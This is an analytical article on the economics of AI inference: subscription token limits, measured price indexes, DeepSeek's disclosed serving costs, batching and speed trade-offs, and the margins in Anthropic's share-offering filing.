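Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee and can use the models up to a limit. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis bought one of each OpenAI and Anthropic plan and ran long coding tasks until it reached the weekly limits. It found that the $200 ChatGPT plan allowed about $14,000 of tokens a month at list prices and the $200 Claude plan about $8,000, as TechSpot reported. SemiAnalysis wrote that people widely believed a $200 plan allowed about $2,000. The original source is its 10 June post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reproduces.

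The average realised price of a plan is all subscribers' fees divided by all the tokens they use, so it depends on how close the typical subscriber comes to the limit. For the $200 ChatGPT plan:

| Share of the limit used | Usage at list prices | Fee as a share of list price |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $14,000 | 1.4% |
| 10% | $1,400 | 14% |
| 1.4% | $200 | 100% |
| 0.5% | $70 | 286% |

SemiAnalysis deliberately put its account in the first row. The test doesn't show how many subscribers are in the other rows. Subscribers in the last row would save money by paying list prices.

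The $14,000 doesn't reveal the serving cost either, because it values the tokens at OpenAI's list price. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) argues that serving them must cost at most 1.4% of that price, since otherwise OpenAI would lose money on a subscriber who reaches the limit. But OpenAI may well lose money on those subscribers and make it back on the rest, as CodeSOTA concedes, comparing this to gyms losing money on members who come every day.

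SemiAnalysis also reports that, on the $20 and $100 plans, Anthropic breaks even when subscribers use about 20% of their limit, and OpenAI at 11.4%. According to CodeSOTA's table of the test results, the limit on those plans is worth 20 times the fee at Anthropic and 35 times at OpenAI. Both companies therefore break even when a subscriber's usage is worth four times the fee at list prices, so serving costs a quarter of the list price at both. Two companies with different models and hardware are unlikely to have exactly the same ratio, so SemiAnalysis probably assumed it. The same experiment is consistent with a serving cost of either 1.4% or 25% of the list price, depending on the provider's assumed profit.

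### Four sources of data on actual purchases

Phillips (2026) points out in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no token price captures all activity. The available sources cover quite different buyers.

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains that the company tracks AI adoption through the card and bill payments of more than 70,000 US businesses. Ramp's April prices for individual models come from businesses that use its software to monitor their token spending. The software also shows how many tokens they bought.

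Those prices are the most direct comparison of list prices and what customers paid. Businesses paid 62 cents per million tokens for Sonnet 4.6, and Ramp attributes the gap between that and the list price to caching. Cached tokens cost 30 cents per million to read with that model and all other tokens cost at least $3, so without other discounts at least 88% of the tokens must have been cache reads. But the same businesses paid $2.31 for GPT-4o and only $1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6, even though GPT-4o's list prices are at most half of Opus's. Businesses probably use the older GPT-4o for short, separate requests with little text to cache. The price paid for a model therefore depends partly on how buyers use it.

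OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and startups. Demirer and colleagues collected OpenRouter's public usage figures and checked many of their findings against Microsoft Azure, which has more large companies among its customers. Models from Chinese developers supplied 59% of the tokens on OpenRouter in one week of June 2026, according to CodeSOTA. Only 6.4% of the businesses on Ramp that spend money on AI use routing platforms such as OpenRouter, so the Ramp and OpenRouter samples overlap little.

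YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) combines OpenRouter data with the cloud bills of large companies that together spend about $20 billion a year on cloud services.

The fourth source is an index of token prices that financial journalists often quote. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* defines it as a daily blended rate across frontier and open-weight providers. Salas's *LLM Token Expenditure Index* describes it as an expenditure-weighted average over more than 400 models that measures willingness to pay. The index is an average price, so when it doubles, the average token costs twice as much, but total spending could have grown by more or less than that. The economist Slok (2026), in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, mistook it for a measure of total spending.

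None of these averages holds quality fixed.

| Source | Period | Change in average price per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Year to March 2025 | down 75%, to $2.50 |
| Demirer and colleagues, OpenRouter | 2025 | roughly flat |
| YipitData, OpenRouter | July to December 2025 | down 44% |
| YipitData, large cloud providers | July to December 2025 | down 20% |
| YipitData, combined | January to May 2026 | down 6% |
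| Silicon Data | Late 2025 to June 2026 | roughly doubled |
| Silicon Data | 2026 peak to 31 August | down by more than half, to $0.97 |
| Ramp | March to September 2026 | down 41%, to $0.68 |

The first row comes from Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025) and the last from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The source for the fall in Silicon Data's index is a Chinese news report, 财联社's *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩* (2026).

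Several of these figures seem to conflict. Demirer and colleagues multiplied tokens by list prices and could not observe caching, which may partly explain why they found a flat price on OpenRouter in a year when YipitData found a steep fall. Ramp reports a peak of $1.15 for March 2026 and an average of 72 cents for April, so either the price fell by more than a third in a month or the two figures come from different samples.

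In the first half of 2026, Silicon Data's index roughly doubled while YipitData's average fell slightly. The two cover different buyers and may also weight prices differently. The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026), which applies list prices to OpenRouter's usage, shows how much weighting can matter. Its spending-weighted price on 22 October was $5.11 per million tokens, but the same page reports daily spending of $32.0 million on 28.1 trillion tokens, or $1.14 per million. The first figure is higher because expensive models account for a larger share of spending than of tokens.

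### When buyers switch to cheaper models

An average can fall while every price rises. In this invented market, buyers move from a strong model to a weak one:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the strong model | $2.00 | $2.20 | up 10% |
| Price of the weak model | $0.20 | $0.22 | up 10% |
| Strong model's share of tokens | 60% | 30% | |
| Average price paid | $1.28 | $0.81 | down 36% |

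Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's level had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average price paid hardly changed in 2025 because buyers kept switching to better models.

In an interview for *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the 2026 fall in the average cost per token to both price cuts and buyers switching to cheaper models. Ramp's figures limit how much of the fall switching can explain. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. Even if all other tokens had been free, that shift would have lowered the average by only 15%. In April, premium models accounted for 45.8% of tokens and 55.9% of cost, so a premium token cost about 1.5 times as much as any other. At that ratio, the shift would have lowered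 the average by 3%.

Since the start of August, the average had fallen by 22% at Anthropic and 38% at OpenAI. Customers switching from frontier models to cheaper ones therefore probably explains a small part of the recent fall. The rest could come from lower list prices, more caching, or switches between models that Ramp puts in the same group. OpenAI, for example, had cut the list price of one small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%.

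### How to build an index of paid prices

Statisticians usually handle changes in the mix by tracking individual products. They compare what buyers paid for the same model in two consecutive months, average the price changes, weighting each model by its share of spending, and multiply the monthly results together. In the invented market, this correctly gives a 10% rise. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a post about a weekly price index, calls changes in the mix the hardest methodological problem and uses a similar method to solve it.

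An AI price index that only tracks each model's own price over time leaves out too much of the fall in prices. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models mostly keep their launch price, so the price of a given capability falls mainly when a new model matches an old one for less. The index therefore needs to link models by capability, so that a new model replaces an older one with the same score.

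It also has to hold the work fixed, or GPT-4o would look more expensive than Opus 4.6 merely because people use it differently. One way is to work out the average paid price of each kind of token (new input, cached input and output) and apply those prices to a standard set of tasks:

paid cost at a fixed score = sum of (tokens of each kind × paid price of that kind) ÷ tasks solved

The index would average this cost over the models that reach the score, weighted by how much buyers spend on each.

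Measuring what customers pay for a fixed level of capability requires invoices after all discounts, split by model, reasoning setting and type of token, as well as benchmark scores and token counts for the same models at the same settings. Ramp has billing data for its customers, and Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI have scores and token counts. Combining these data could produce an index for US businesses that pay by the token. Subscriptions would be much harder to include, because only the providers know how many tokens all their subscribers use.

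Buyers who learn to cache more of their input pay less even when no seller changes a price. The index should hold the cached share of input constant if it tracks sellers' prices, but let it vary if it tracks what users pay for a capability.

Such an index would probably be well above the fixed-score prices from Epoch AI and MIT, which are based on the cheapest model available. Demirer and colleagues found that prices for models with similar scores can differ a hundredfold, and that people keep buying some of the expensive ones. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score, but they supplied only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. If buyers are slow to switch, the price they pay for a fixed score could also fall months or years later than the lowest price does.

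## DeepSeek's disclosure of what it costs to serve a model

Only the provider knows what it spends to produce tokens, as invoices show just the price customers pay. On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek published one day's costs for serving its V3 and R1 models, along with the number of tokens they processed. ThePrint's *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* reported that the company had never revealed anything about its profit margins before.

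The figures come from DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a technical description of the service. They cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time, and include every request from the website, the app and outside developers.

### From chip-hours to "545%"

The service ran on an average of 226.75 nodes, which are servers with eight H800 chips each. DeepSeek priced the chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, as it had in its training bill for V3:

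226.75 nodes × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

The models read 608 billion input tokens that day and wrote 168 billion output tokens. Of the input, 342 billion tokens came from a cache. To estimate revenue, DeepSeek priced every token at R1's list rates:

| | Tokens | R1's price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
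| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding the token counts. Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of $474,955, which is 5.45 times the cost, hence the "545%". The Decoder called this a "profit margin of 545 percent", but a profit margin normally means profit as a share of revenue, which can't exceed 100%. By that definition, the margin is 84.5%:

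$474,955 ÷ $562,027 = 84.5%

It has nothing to do with the 85% margin reported for Anthropic, which is a separate figure.

Dividing $87,072 by 776 billion tokens gives an average serving cost of 11.2 cents per million tokens. At R1's list prices, the average revenue would have been 72 cents per million.

The 11 cents is an average across cached input, new input and output tokens, which differ widely in cost. DeepSeek reports that a node processes about 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached ones, or generates about 14,800 output tokens. At $16 per node-hour, that is 6 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. If cached tokens cost nothing, new input costs about 14 cents per million, and output costs a little over twice as much. By comparison, R1's list price for output was four times its list price for new input.

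Multiplying the 6 and 30 cents by the day's tokens gives almost exactly $87,072, so the throughput figures must be averages over all the hours the nodes were in service, including quiet ones, rather than peak speeds.

### Theoretical revenue and actual revenue

DeepSeek wrote that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the $562,027 its tokens would have earned at list price, because V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and prices fell automatically at night. Providers rarely distinguish between these two figures in public.

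DeepSeek did not publish its actual revenue, so outsiders can't tell whether the service made money that day. It needed to collect 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover its $87,072 cost. If customers paid for a third of the tokens, and the average price was half of R1's because of V3's lower rates and the night discount, revenue would have been about $94,000 and the margin 7% instead of 84.5%.

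The list prices of V3 and R1 also followed serving cost only loosely. R1 is V3 with further training, so both models have the same number of parameters and use about the same computation per token. R1's tokens may cost somewhat more to serve when its long reasoning fills up memory, but most of R1's higher price was probably margin.

### What the $87,072 leaves out

The cost covers only chip time. *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) points out that the figure excludes staff and research and development. It also excludes training, but at 43,536 chip-hours a day, serving would within 64 days have used as many chip-hours as V3's whole final training run.

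The calculation also leaves out most of the cost of idle capacity, because it counts only the nodes the service was using. The service needed 278 nodes at its peak, and at night DeepSeek moved the spare ones to research and training. A company that only serves models has no training runs to move them to, so it would have to pay for all 278 around the clock or turn customers away at peak times.

The $2 rent is an assumption, and the cost per token is proportional to it. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives $1.17 an hour as the cost to a very large company of owning and running an H100, the chip from which Nvidia derived the H800. The table recalculates DeepSeek's figures for the day at that cost, at an arbitrary $4, and with all 278 nodes running all day.

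| Assumption | Daily cost | Cost per million tokens | Margin at R1's list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own figures | $87,072 | 11 cents | 84.5% |
| 278 nodes all day | $106,752 | 14 cents | 81% |
| $1.17 per chip-hour | $50,937 | 7 cents | 91% |
| $4 per chip-hour | $174,144 | 22 cents | 69% |

None of these changes matters as much as the gap between theoretical and actual revenue.

### Why large batches are cheap

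The figures also depend on how many people were using the service, because the requests in a batch share each reading of the model's parameters from memory. In Erdil's model of serving costs, a larger batch stops lowering the cost per token when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. For an ordinary model, that happens at:

best batch size = bytes per parameter × FLOP per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)

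An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations and read 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so with 2 bytes per parameter the best batch size is about 300 requests. With smaller batches, the chip is idle part of the time while data arrives from memory, and larger batches make each user wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

Mixture-of-experts models such as V3 need much larger batches. Each layer of V3 has 256 blocks of parameters called experts, and each token uses eight of them. Different users' tokens mostly need different experts, so they share less of the reading. If tokens choose experts at random, the share that a chip has to read for a batch of *b* tokens is:

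share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 8/256)^b

One token uses 3% of the experts and a batch of 32 tokens uses 64%. The batch processes 32 times as many tokens but reads 20 times as many experts, so the reading per token falls only 1.6-fold, compared with 32-fold in an ordinary model. The formula is roughly right in practice. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) measured 50% to 60% of R1's experts in use at a batch of about 32.

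DeepSeek's solution is expert parallelism, which spreads the experts over many chips. It links 18 nodes into a group of 144 chips to generate output, and each chip holds only two of these experts per layer, plus one that every token uses. Each user receives a reported average of 20 to 22 tokens a second, so a node's 14,800 tokens a second correspond to about 700 simultaneous requests, or 12,700 for the group. Each expert then processes about 400 tokens at every step, compared with about 22 on a single node with the same number of requests per chip.

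This arrangement requires the chips to exchange data constantly. DeepSeek divides each batch in two, so that the chips can exchange data for one half while they compute the other. One overloaded chip can delay the whole group, so DeepSeek also keeps 32 extra copies of experts and tries to balance the load.

Costs this low require enough customers. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost 2.6-fold, and its own tests found the steepest change at even lower traffic. A small host that downloads V3 has the same parameters as DeepSeek, but its cost may be far above 30 cents per million output tokens.

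### Paying for speed

A provider can make a model answer faster by using smaller batches and more chips per request, but both raise the cost of a token. Speed is also limited because the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes microseconds no matter how little data it involves. For short conversations, Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth would shorten the wait for each token by only about 20%.

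The same model gives a rule of thumb for ordinary language models: top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of size. Starting from 400 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion. Both predictions were consistent with the fastest commercial services on Nvidia chips at the time.

Recent tests support the emphasis on delays. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates that eight B200 chips have enough memory bandwidth to generate 3,047 tokens a second for a single user of GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model. Conventional software reached 256 at best. A program called TileRT reached 494 by running the whole model as one continuous job instead of thousands of short ones, but it can serve only one request at a time on each server.

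Erdil's model puts the cost of serving V3 at $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens a second, also with chips at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's service produced output for 30 cents per million tokens at about 21 tokens a second. The two figures are compatible, since output in Erdil's scenario is more than five times as fast and costs 3.7 times as much. Erdil's estimate also assumes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. In Erdil's model, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a roughly constant cost per token.

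Long conversations add a cost that batching can't spread, because each conversation has its own KV cache, the stored data on earlier text that the model reads for every token it writes. With 100,000 tokens of earlier text, Mistral Large 2 has to read 36 gigabytes per output token, which alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. V3 compresses its cache and needs about a sixth as much memory traffic, although it does more arithmetic in return. Conversations on the day DeepSeek disclosed averaged only about 5,000 tokens of earlier text, so its figure of 30 cents is little guide to the cost of agents that work through long files.

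### Costs measured on open benchmarks

Since October 2025, outsiders have been able to measure some of these costs directly. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced a SemiAnalysis benchmark that runs open-weight models on many kinds of chip, records the number of tokens at each speed, and divides the hourly cost of the chips by that number. The benchmark's successor is InferenceX.

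The table puts some of its results for output tokens next to the two earlier figures.

| Model and chips | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 on H800, DeepSeek's service, February 2025 | 20 to 22 | $0.30 |
| V3 on H100, Erdil's model | 116 | $1.10 |
| R1 on H200 or better, February 2026 | about 35 | at most $2.96 |
| R1 on B200, February 2026 | 50 | $0.56 |
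| R1 on B200, February 2026 | 125 | about $4 |
| V4 Pro on GB300, June 2026 | 50 | $0.16 |

Increasing speed from 50 to 125 tokens a second on the same B200 chips raises the cost about sevenfold. This is similar in size to the yearly fall in the cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score, which is 5- to 10-fold on the MIT estimate. Comparisons of serving costs over time therefore have to hold both speed and capability constant.

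The $2.96 is Patel and colleagues' estimate of the most that Crusoe, a cloud company, was spending per million output tokens to serve R1. Crusoe charged $5.40, which implies a gross margin of at least 45%. For a million input tokens, it charged $1.35 and spent at most 23 cents, a margin of at least 83%. These estimates assume that Crusoe used the latest serving methods and that its chips were never idle, so the real margins could be lower.

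This ceiling is ten times DeepSeek's 30 cents for a model of the same size. Crusoe's service was faster, and the benchmark used longer inputs than DeepSeek's average. DeepSeek's engineers had also tuned their system for one model. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

The last row comes from *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, so each token takes about a third more arithmetic than with V3. The benchmark's 16 cents for V4 Pro is based on the cost of owning the chips, while DeepSeek's 30 cents for V3 was based on renting them. At an ownership cost of $1.17 per chip-hour, V3's output would have cost about 18 cents. On that basis, the cost of a token hardly fell in 16 months,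 but users got a much better model at more than twice the speed.

Software changes alone can alter the measured cost of serving a model within weeks. Between V4 Pro's release in late April and 5 June, B200 chips went from producing a given number of tokens per unit of power to producing about 1.7 times as many. On AMD's MI355X, throughput rose more than a hundredfold in under five weeks, though the first version was too slow to use. A serving cost measured in a model's first days is therefore likely to be too high.

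#### Agents and cached tokens

The early benchmarks used random text, which rules out any savings from caching. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added a test called AgentX that replays real coding sessions. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for serving models, reports that the test's median request contains 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and that more than 96% of the input comes from a cache.

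On this test, V4 Pro costs about 1.1 cents per million tokens on B300 chips at 50 tokens a second per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*. That is a tenth of DeepSeek's 11 cents in 2025, but a cost per million tokens is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of tokens, and nearly all the tokens in this test are cached input. At 1.1 cents per million, the median request would cost about 0.16 cents. Attributing that whole cost to the request's 444 output tokens would give roughly $3.50 per million.

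A model's design matters more for such long inputs. Techzine reports that with a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs. DeepSeek's 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide even to its own current costs for agents.

### How much carries over to closed models

The trade-off between speed and cost almost certainly applies to closed models, since it comes from the way chips work. Anthropic's prices are consistent with this. At launch, the fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost 6 to 12 times the normal price for about 2.5 times the speed, close to the sevenfold rise in cost that Patel and colleagues measured for R1. But prices don't have to follow costs this closely, and Anthropic now charges only double for the fast version of Opus 5.5.

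The level of the costs is much harder to apply to other companies' models. Chen, Patel and Nishball chose V3 for their benchmark partly because they consider it the best public match for the size and structure of GPT-4o and GPT-5, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that they are similar. Even if they are, and GPT-5.2 costs the same per token to serve as V3, its margin remains uncertain. At GPT-5.2's list price of $14 per million output tokens, OpenAI's margin would be 98% if the cost were 30 cents and 71% if it were $4, the cost for R1 at 125 tokens a second.

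CodeSOTA tried to adjust for these differences with a simulation. It started from DeepSeek's 30 cents and applied 100,000 random combinations of four adjustments, including 1.5 to 10 times as much computation per token and chips that cost 1 to 4.5 times as much. The median estimate for a leading Western model was $2.41 per million output tokens, and 80% of the results fell between $1.17 and $4.73.

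That range reflects CodeSOTA's guesses about the adjustments more than any measurement. One adjustment assumes that chips are idle 20% to 65% of the time, but DeepSeek's 30 cents already includes the quiet periods of the nodes in service, so the simulation probably counts some idle time twice and overstates the cost. The simulation doesn't adjust for speed, which would raise the estimate if closed models answer faster than 21 tokens a second. It also ignores the length of conversations.

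CodeSOTA supports its estimate by noting that several Chinese models sell for less than its simulated cost or within its range. For example, V4 Pro's output cost 87 cents per million tokens in June 2026. That price is good evidence that a company can serve V4 Pro for less than 87 cents, but it isn't evidence about the size of Claude or GPT models, which is the largest unknown in the simulation.

DeepSeek's calculation needed only a few operating figures: how many chips the service used, for how long, and how many tokens of each kind they processed. Outsiders could use the average speed and the length of conversations to compare the result with their own measurements. CodeSOTA wrote in June 2026 that no other leading developer had published such data. For closed models, outsiders have to start from total spending and revenue.

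## Company accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its accounts for the first time on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. A company that wants to list on a US stock exchange must give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a prospectus, which describes its business and finances to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) included results up to the end of June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. Auditors have checked the 2025 annual figures but not those for 2026.

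DeepSeek calculated dollar amounts from the chips, hours and tokens it counted over one day. Anthropic reports its quarterly spending but not its token counts.

### Revenue and compute in the prospectus

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.956 billion and spent $9.863 billion on "compute and infrastructure", according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile based on the filing. That is $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute, down from $2.08 in the second quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls this ratio "compute efficiency".

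| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Share left after all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.58 | below zero |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | $0.67 to $0.69 | below zero |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | $1.40 | 28% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | $2.08 | 52% |
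| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | 42% |

The figures marked "about" come from the reported ratios and the first-half total of $8.945 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is a range because Tully gives the ratio as both 67 cents and 0.69.

The compute expense includes training new models as well as serving customers, as Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, points out. The last column is therefore not a gross margin, but it does set a floor for the margin on serving. If all the compute in the third quarter had gone to serving, 42% of revenue would have remained:

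1 − 9.863 ÷ 16.956 = 42%

Every dollar that went to training instead raises the true figure:

serving margin = 1 − 0.58 × (share of compute used for serving)

| Share of third-quarter compute used for serving | Serving margin |
|---|---|
| 100% | 42% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 25% | 85% |

This floor accounts only for compute, so Anthropic's gross margin could be lower if the company also counts customer support or payment fees as costs of delivering the service. The method also fails for 2025, when compute cost more than the company's revenue.

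Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), blames the loss mainly on two items. It spent $5.0 billion on compute bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

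The donations are not part of the compute expense, so they don't affect the ratio. The short-term compute could explain the whole decline if it cost about 50% more than compute under long contracts. To keep the ratio at 2.08, Anthropic would have had to spend about $8.2 billion on compute, $1.7 billion less than it did. At a 50% premium, the $5.0 billion of short-term compute would have cost about $3.3 billion under long contracts, which would have saved that $1.7 billion. Anthropic doesn't disclose the premium. If the second quarter also included some short-term compute, the premium would have to be higher to explain the whole decline.

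The ratio also depends on when capacity arrives. Anthropic usually contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), which compares the company to an airline that must pay for its leased planes whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter, revenue grew by 144% and compute by 64%. In the third, revenue grew by 47% and compute by 77%. These figures don't show how the cost of a token changed, because idle chips cost the same as busy ones.

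A change in accounting will make later quarters harder to compare. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought cloud services and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accountants treat such leases more like an investment and spread the cost over time, so the cost of the same chips could fall in different quarters depending on the type of contract.

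### What the 85% margin measures

The most quoted margin from the filing is the one in the headline of Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, an article for the news site The Information. It appeared after the first version of the prospectus, which had no third-quarter results. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives the numbers needed to reproduce it. In the first half of 2026, the cost of revenue for the tokens Anthropic served to customers was $2.4 billion:

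1 − 2.4 ÷ 16.286 = 85%

The 85% is therefore almost certainly the gross margin for January to June 2026. It leaves out training, so it can't be set against the 42%, which also comes from a different period. The same six months give several margins, depending on what one subtracts:

| Subtracted from first-half revenue | Amount | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $2.4 billion | 85% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | 45% |
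| Operating expenses without stock pay and donated shares | $14.7 billion | 10% |
| All operating expenses | $17.0 billion | −4% |

The first two rows also imply that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute expense was part of its cost of revenue. The other $6.5 billion or more paid for training, experiments and anything else Anthropic runs on its chips.

If the split was the same in the third quarter, the gross margin fell only to about 84%. But if all $5.0 billion of short-term compute went to serving customers, the margin was at most 71%. Anthropic may well have rented chips at short notice because demand exceeded its forecasts, in which case the margin would be closer to 71%. Without the third-quarter cost of revenue, it isn't safe to assume that the margin stayed at 85%.

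Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of "computing and infrastructure costs" for research and development in the first half. That label must be wrong, because the figure exceeds the company's entire compute expense of $8.945 billion. The figure is probably the whole research and development budget, including salaries. If so, about $4.9 billion of operating expenses remain for sales, marketing and administration, and these could include two costs that affect the margin.

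A company can count the compute for free users as a cost of revenue or as marketing. If Anthropic counts it as marketing, the 85% figure applies only to paying customers.

The other is the cloud companies' share. Lorica reports that 48% of first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each of them. If the marketplaces kept 20% of those sales, and Anthropic recorded the full sale as revenue and their cut as a selling expense, they would have received about $1.6 billion. Counting that as a cost of delivery would lower the margin from 85% to 76%. The 20% is hypothetical, but a cut of about that size would matter more than most of the disagreements between analysts.

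#### The margin a year earlier

Kahn reports that the cost of revenue rose 135% from the first half of 2025, which implies it was about $1.0 billion in that half. Revenue in the same half was $1.16 billion, so the gross margin was only about 12%. Over the next year, the cost per dollar of revenue fell about sixfold, from 88 cents to 15.

The cost of a token may have fallen by more or less than sixfold, because that figure also depends on the price. If customers moved to more expensive models, each token brought in more revenue and the ratio improved without any saving on chips. But Anthropic's list prices did not rise nearly sixfold. Sonnet stayed at $3 and $15 until the middle of 2026, and Opus became cheaper. Unless Anthropic moved large costs to another heading, serving a token probably became much cheaper.

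### Outside estimates against the filing

Before the prospectus, outsiders relied on leaks. Epoch AI used reports in The Information to break down Anthropic's spending in 2025. The company expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss, before interest, tax and depreciation, of $5.2 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. (The match with Kahn's $9.7 billion for half of 2026 is accidental.) The Information also reported $4.1 billion for training and a gross margin of 40%, from which Epoch AI inferred the cost of inference:

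$4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion

Epoch AI's total for training and inference is $6.8 billion. The filing's figures imply that compute and infrastructure cost $7.3 billion to $7.4 billion in 2025, about 8% more.

Timing explains very little of it. Epoch AI used a projection from December 2025, and actual revenue was $4.585 billion. At a 40% margin, the revenue above that projection would add only about $50 million to inference costs.

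An error in the projected inference cost could explain more of the gap. Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* cites a January 2026 report by The Information that inference had cost 23% more than Anthropic anticipated. Adding 23% to the $2.7 billion raises the total to $7.4 billion, which would close the gap. But the 40% margin may already include the overrun. In that case, removing the overrun from the $2.7 billion gives a planned cost of $2.2 billion and a planned margin of 51%, which may reflect a target of about half.

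The cost categories probably differ too. "Compute and infrastructure" can include storage, free usage and employees' own use of Claude, which a leaked training figure or a margin on paying customers might omit. If the $2.7 billion included payments to cloud marketplaces, however, Epoch AI's figure for compute alone would be lower and the gap wider.

Being within 8% of the filing is good for an estimate built from press reports. The filing's total can't confirm how Epoch AI divided the money between training and inference, but the first-half figures give that split some support. If inference cost about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025 and $2.7 billion over the year, the margin in the second half was about 49%, which is between the margins before it (12%) and after it (85%).

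Outsiders could not have worked out how compute spending was split by assuming a typical share for inference, because that share varies widely between companies. Epoch AI puts it at 40% for Anthropic, 21% for MiniMax and 5% for Z.ai, though the last two figures cover only parts of 2025.

Another outside estimate fits the filing less well. MindStudio, a software vendor, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's inference margin rose from 38% to 70% in a year. The filing's 85% is well above that. The 70% probably doesn't apply to the first quarter of 2026, because serving would then have cost $1.4 billion in that quarter, leaving only $1.0 billion for the second, when revenue more than doubled. The estimate more likely covers an earlier period or includes costs that Anthropic records elsewhere.

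Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of AI companies who writes *Where's Your Ed At*, argued before the filing that Anthropic's costs rise in line with its revenue. He doubted that serving could have become profitable within six months. The first-half accounts contradict this, since revenue grew 14-fold in a year while the cost of revenue grew 2.35-fold. The third quarter fits his view better, because total compute grew faster than revenue, though some of that compute was for training.

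Even figures published days apart can disagree. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The amendment five days later gave $16.956 billion and 15%. The revenue figures are within 1% of each other, but the implied profits differ by about $700 million, because a small percentage error in revenue or costs causes a much larger percentage error in profit.

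### Price cuts worth $600 million

Anthropic also reported losing about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts", according to the amendment quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Some of that loss probably came from Sonnet 5, which launched on June 30 at a price one third lower than Sonnet 4.6's.

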